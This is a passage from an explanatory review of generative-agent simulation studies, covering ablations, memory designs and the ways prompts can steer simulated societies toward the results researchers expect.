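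Testing whether planning made the party more likely would have been very expensive in 2023, when a single run cost thousands of dollars. If the party took place in 90 percent of ordinary runs and 50 percent of runs without planning, researchers would need about 20 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting even this large difference.

### Reruns with a part missing

Some later researchers reran their simulations with parts removed, as Altera did with its villagers' social awareness. *CitySim* removed five modules one at a time (beliefs about places, daily planning, goals, needs and personas) and scored how human-like the agents seemed. Removing the needs module lowered the scores for daily activities and reactions to events the most, because agents could no longer interrupt or reorder their plans when they were hungry or tired. Removing personas sharply lowered every score.

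These results support the idea that built-in needs and character descriptions help make a simulated person's day believable. But a day can be believable without including a project. For example, a composer who regularly stops to eat may seem more human than one who finishes the piece.

The 60-day simulation by Gong and colleagues comes closer to a test of projects. When they stopped the model from creating new goals, their characters gradually ran out of things to work on. They also compared examples from the full system with examples from a version without outside events. Characters in the full system responded to a new research paper and a planned walk, while those in the other version carried on with their project work. Outside events can therefore draw characters away from a project, and these characters kept going for two weeks without them. The researchers ran each version only once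 and did not measure this effect directly.

Removing one component at a time can also hide a cause when another component does the same job. Suppose Eddy Lin can return to his composition on the second morning either because his agent summary mentions it or because the program retrieves the previous day's plan. If each route works 80 percent of the time, independently of the other, he returns in 96 percent of runs. Removing either route lowers this only to 80 percent, so each seems to matter little, even though removing both lowers it to zero.

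### Simple and elaborate memory

Smallville's memory has scores, reflections and a summary, but agents with much simpler memories can also produce complicated group behavior. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put nine GPT-3.5 agents in a world with little food. Each day an agent could farm, trade, rob or donate. An agent being robbed could resist or concede, and if it conceded, the robber became its permanent superior and protector. Each agent's memory was a plain log of the last 30 actions that involved it.

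In all four baseline runs, the agents ended up under a single ruler. Across 85 runs, robbery fell from 39 percent of actions before a single ruler emerged to 4 percent afterwards. Agents with a memory of only one day took more than 90 days on average to reach a single ruler. Erasing an agent's memory whenever its rank changed lengthened the process from 21 days to 36.

However, much of this dependence on memory came from the prompt. It told the victim of a robbery that it "wouldn't want to concede" if it had never lost to the robber, and that conceding made sense only after many defeats. An agent with no record of its defeats could hardly meet that condition.

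The rules also favored a single ruler. Contracts were permanent, so an agent that conceded could never regain its independence, and it brought all its subordinates with it. Eight concessions by independent agents were therefore enough to leave one of the nine as the sole ruler. The designers' rules provided most of the path from the history of defeats in the log to a state.

Hansen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that plain logs are enough in simpler settings, and they gave the agents in their energy economy a log of the last ten rounds. They removed memory and discussion separately, which helps separate the two parts of the first of the five explanations. Without a discussion before each round, agents more often chose the same job as another agent and had to share any reward. These clashes rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run under the competitive goal and from 8.6 to 21.4 under the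 cooperative one. Part of the rise may have come from the energy agents saved by not talking, which kept more of them active and competing for jobs.

Removing memory had little effect on clashes, but it led agents to attempt harder questions. In this economy, conversation helped agents coordinate within a round, while memory helped each agent learn from earlier rounds. A party like Isabella's needs both, because the guests have to hear about it and then remember it.

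Gong and colleagues also compared two simple kinds of memory. One put the entire history in the prompt, and the other put in a running summary and the last three days. With both, more than 70 percent of actions were near-duplicates. The full history produced 3.9 meaningful series of related actions per 1,000 turns, where a turn is one character in one time slot, and the summary produced 6.4. The full system, which has stored goals and a changing world, produced 21.4, so the form of the memory mattered less than the rest of the software.

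Nobody seems to have run the same town with a plain log and with Smallville's memory to see which produces more lasting projects.

### Prompts that contain the result

Dai and colleagues' instruction about conceding illustrates a common problem. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers. The acronym stands for six requirements: varied profiles, real interaction, lasting memory, minimal control over behavior, agents that don't know what the experiment tests, and comparison with real human data. Only 14 of the simulations met all six.

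To check for minimal control, the researchers had six language models judge whether each prompt steered agents toward the expected result. The models flagged 50.6 percent of the prompts. They agreed only moderately with human judges, partly because they tended to mistake personality traits for steering. Among open-ended agent societies, the category closest to Smallville, about three of the eight with enough information passed this check.

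The researchers then repeated five published experiments under stricter conditions:

| Published effect | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents come to believe fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friendships and enmities among three agents become "balanced" | Gave agents personalities and had them infer relationships from conversation | Balanced groups fell from 61% to 34% |
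| A message keeps its meaning along a chain of 15 agents | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | Meaning drifted faster |
| Agents adopt the majority's answer | Replaced a count of others' answers with a conversation | Fewer agents switched |
| A few agents attract a large share of the friendships | Gave agents personalities and replaced friend counts with conversations | The pattern remained |

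Four of the effects weakened, although a third of the agents still believed the fake news without being told to be biased. Most of these reruns used models from 2023 or 2024, so the same changes might affect newer models differently.

The friendship experiment is also evidence about the model's habit of following familiar patterns. In balance theory, a well-known idea from 1940s psychology, the enemy of my enemy is my friend. When the prompt listed who liked whom, agents often cited the theory in their reasoning and acted on it. When they had to work out the relationships from conversation, an agent with two friends who were enemies typically stayed friends with both. Letting the agents talk made almost no difference by itself, but the result changed when the researchers also gave them personalities and made the theory harder to recognize.

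This problem may grow as models improve. The six models, all from 2026, correctly identified what a simulation was testing in 65.2 percent of cases. In an earlier review of a smaller set of papers, models from 2024 and 2025 had done so in 50.8 percent.

*The PIMMUR Principles* also gives a test for steering. An instruction counts as steering if the simulation could run without it but the reported effect would probably disappear. Smallville could run without Isabella's intention, but there would probably be no party at Hobbs Cafe, so by this test the designers steered the town toward a party.

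The researchers acknowledge that the most accurate way to judge an instruction is to remove it and see what happens, but this was not feasible for 576 simulations.

### Adding one sentence

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, did something similar on a smaller scale. They added one sentence to every agent's description and compared the run with a baseline that had the same model, background text and starting conditions but lacked the sentence. They repeated each comparison with different models and wordings and took the average:

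effect of a sentence = average of (outcome with the sentence − outcome without it)

Of 23 sentences tested in four simulated settings, 12 clearly had the predicted effect. The most thorough test was a game in which four participants repeatedly chose how many of their 20 credits to put into a shared fund. In the baseline, they contributed something in 84.8 percent of their decisions. The sentence "You take the option that leaves you the most credits" lowered this by 78.6 percentage points, and all 26 wordings of it worked.

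Other sentences had less consistent effects. One that told participants to contribute about as much as they expected from others raised the rate by 12 points when placed at the end of the description, but by only about 4 points near the beginning. For another, which expressed a dislike of ending up with less than others, half of the 26 wordings moved the result in the opposite of the predicted direction. A designer who tests only one wording can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about what a character description does.

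The experiments also show how easily researchers can mistake the effect of a description for the effect of interaction. In one setting, 16 participants moved between tables and saw what their previous group had contributed. A sentence about tending to do what the people around them were doing raised average contributions by 1.76 credits from a baseline of 5.93. The increase was already there in the first round, before anyone had seen what anyone else did, so it could not have started with generosity spreading from person to person.

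The same check would help in a simulated town. If residents described as sociable organized more clubs, researchers would need to see whether the plans for those clubs appeared before or after the residents started talking to one another.

### What remains untested

Only one of these studies measured whether characters had projects:

| Experiment | Proposed source it tests | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
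| Park and colleagues | Memory and planning | Believability of interview answers |
| *CitySim* | Descriptions, planning and needs | How human-like the agents seemed |
| Gong and colleagues | Planning, in the form of stored goals | Active projects and series of related actions |
| Dai and colleagues | Memory | Time until a single ruler emerged |
| Hansen and colleagues | Memory and interaction | Job choices, donations and survival |
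| *The PIMMUR Principles* | Interaction and familiar patterns | Beliefs, friendships and messages |
| Liu and colleagues | Descriptions | Moves, contributions and opinions |

Studies that vary personas likewise measured mostly personality, opinions and social ties. No experiment has shown that removing needs ends a lasting project. The model's tendency to continue familiar stories is the hardest source of plans to test, because designers cannot switch it off. Researchers can only compare familiar situations with unfamiliar ones, or one model with another.

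The most direct test of Smallville would compare four versions of the town, with and without Isabella's intention and with and without the daily planner. Researchers would run each version about 20 times, record every project that lasted overnight, and trace each one to the first sentence that mentioned it. Such a test is now affordable, since 80 week-long runs with ten characters would cost less than $600 in the system by Gong and colleagues.
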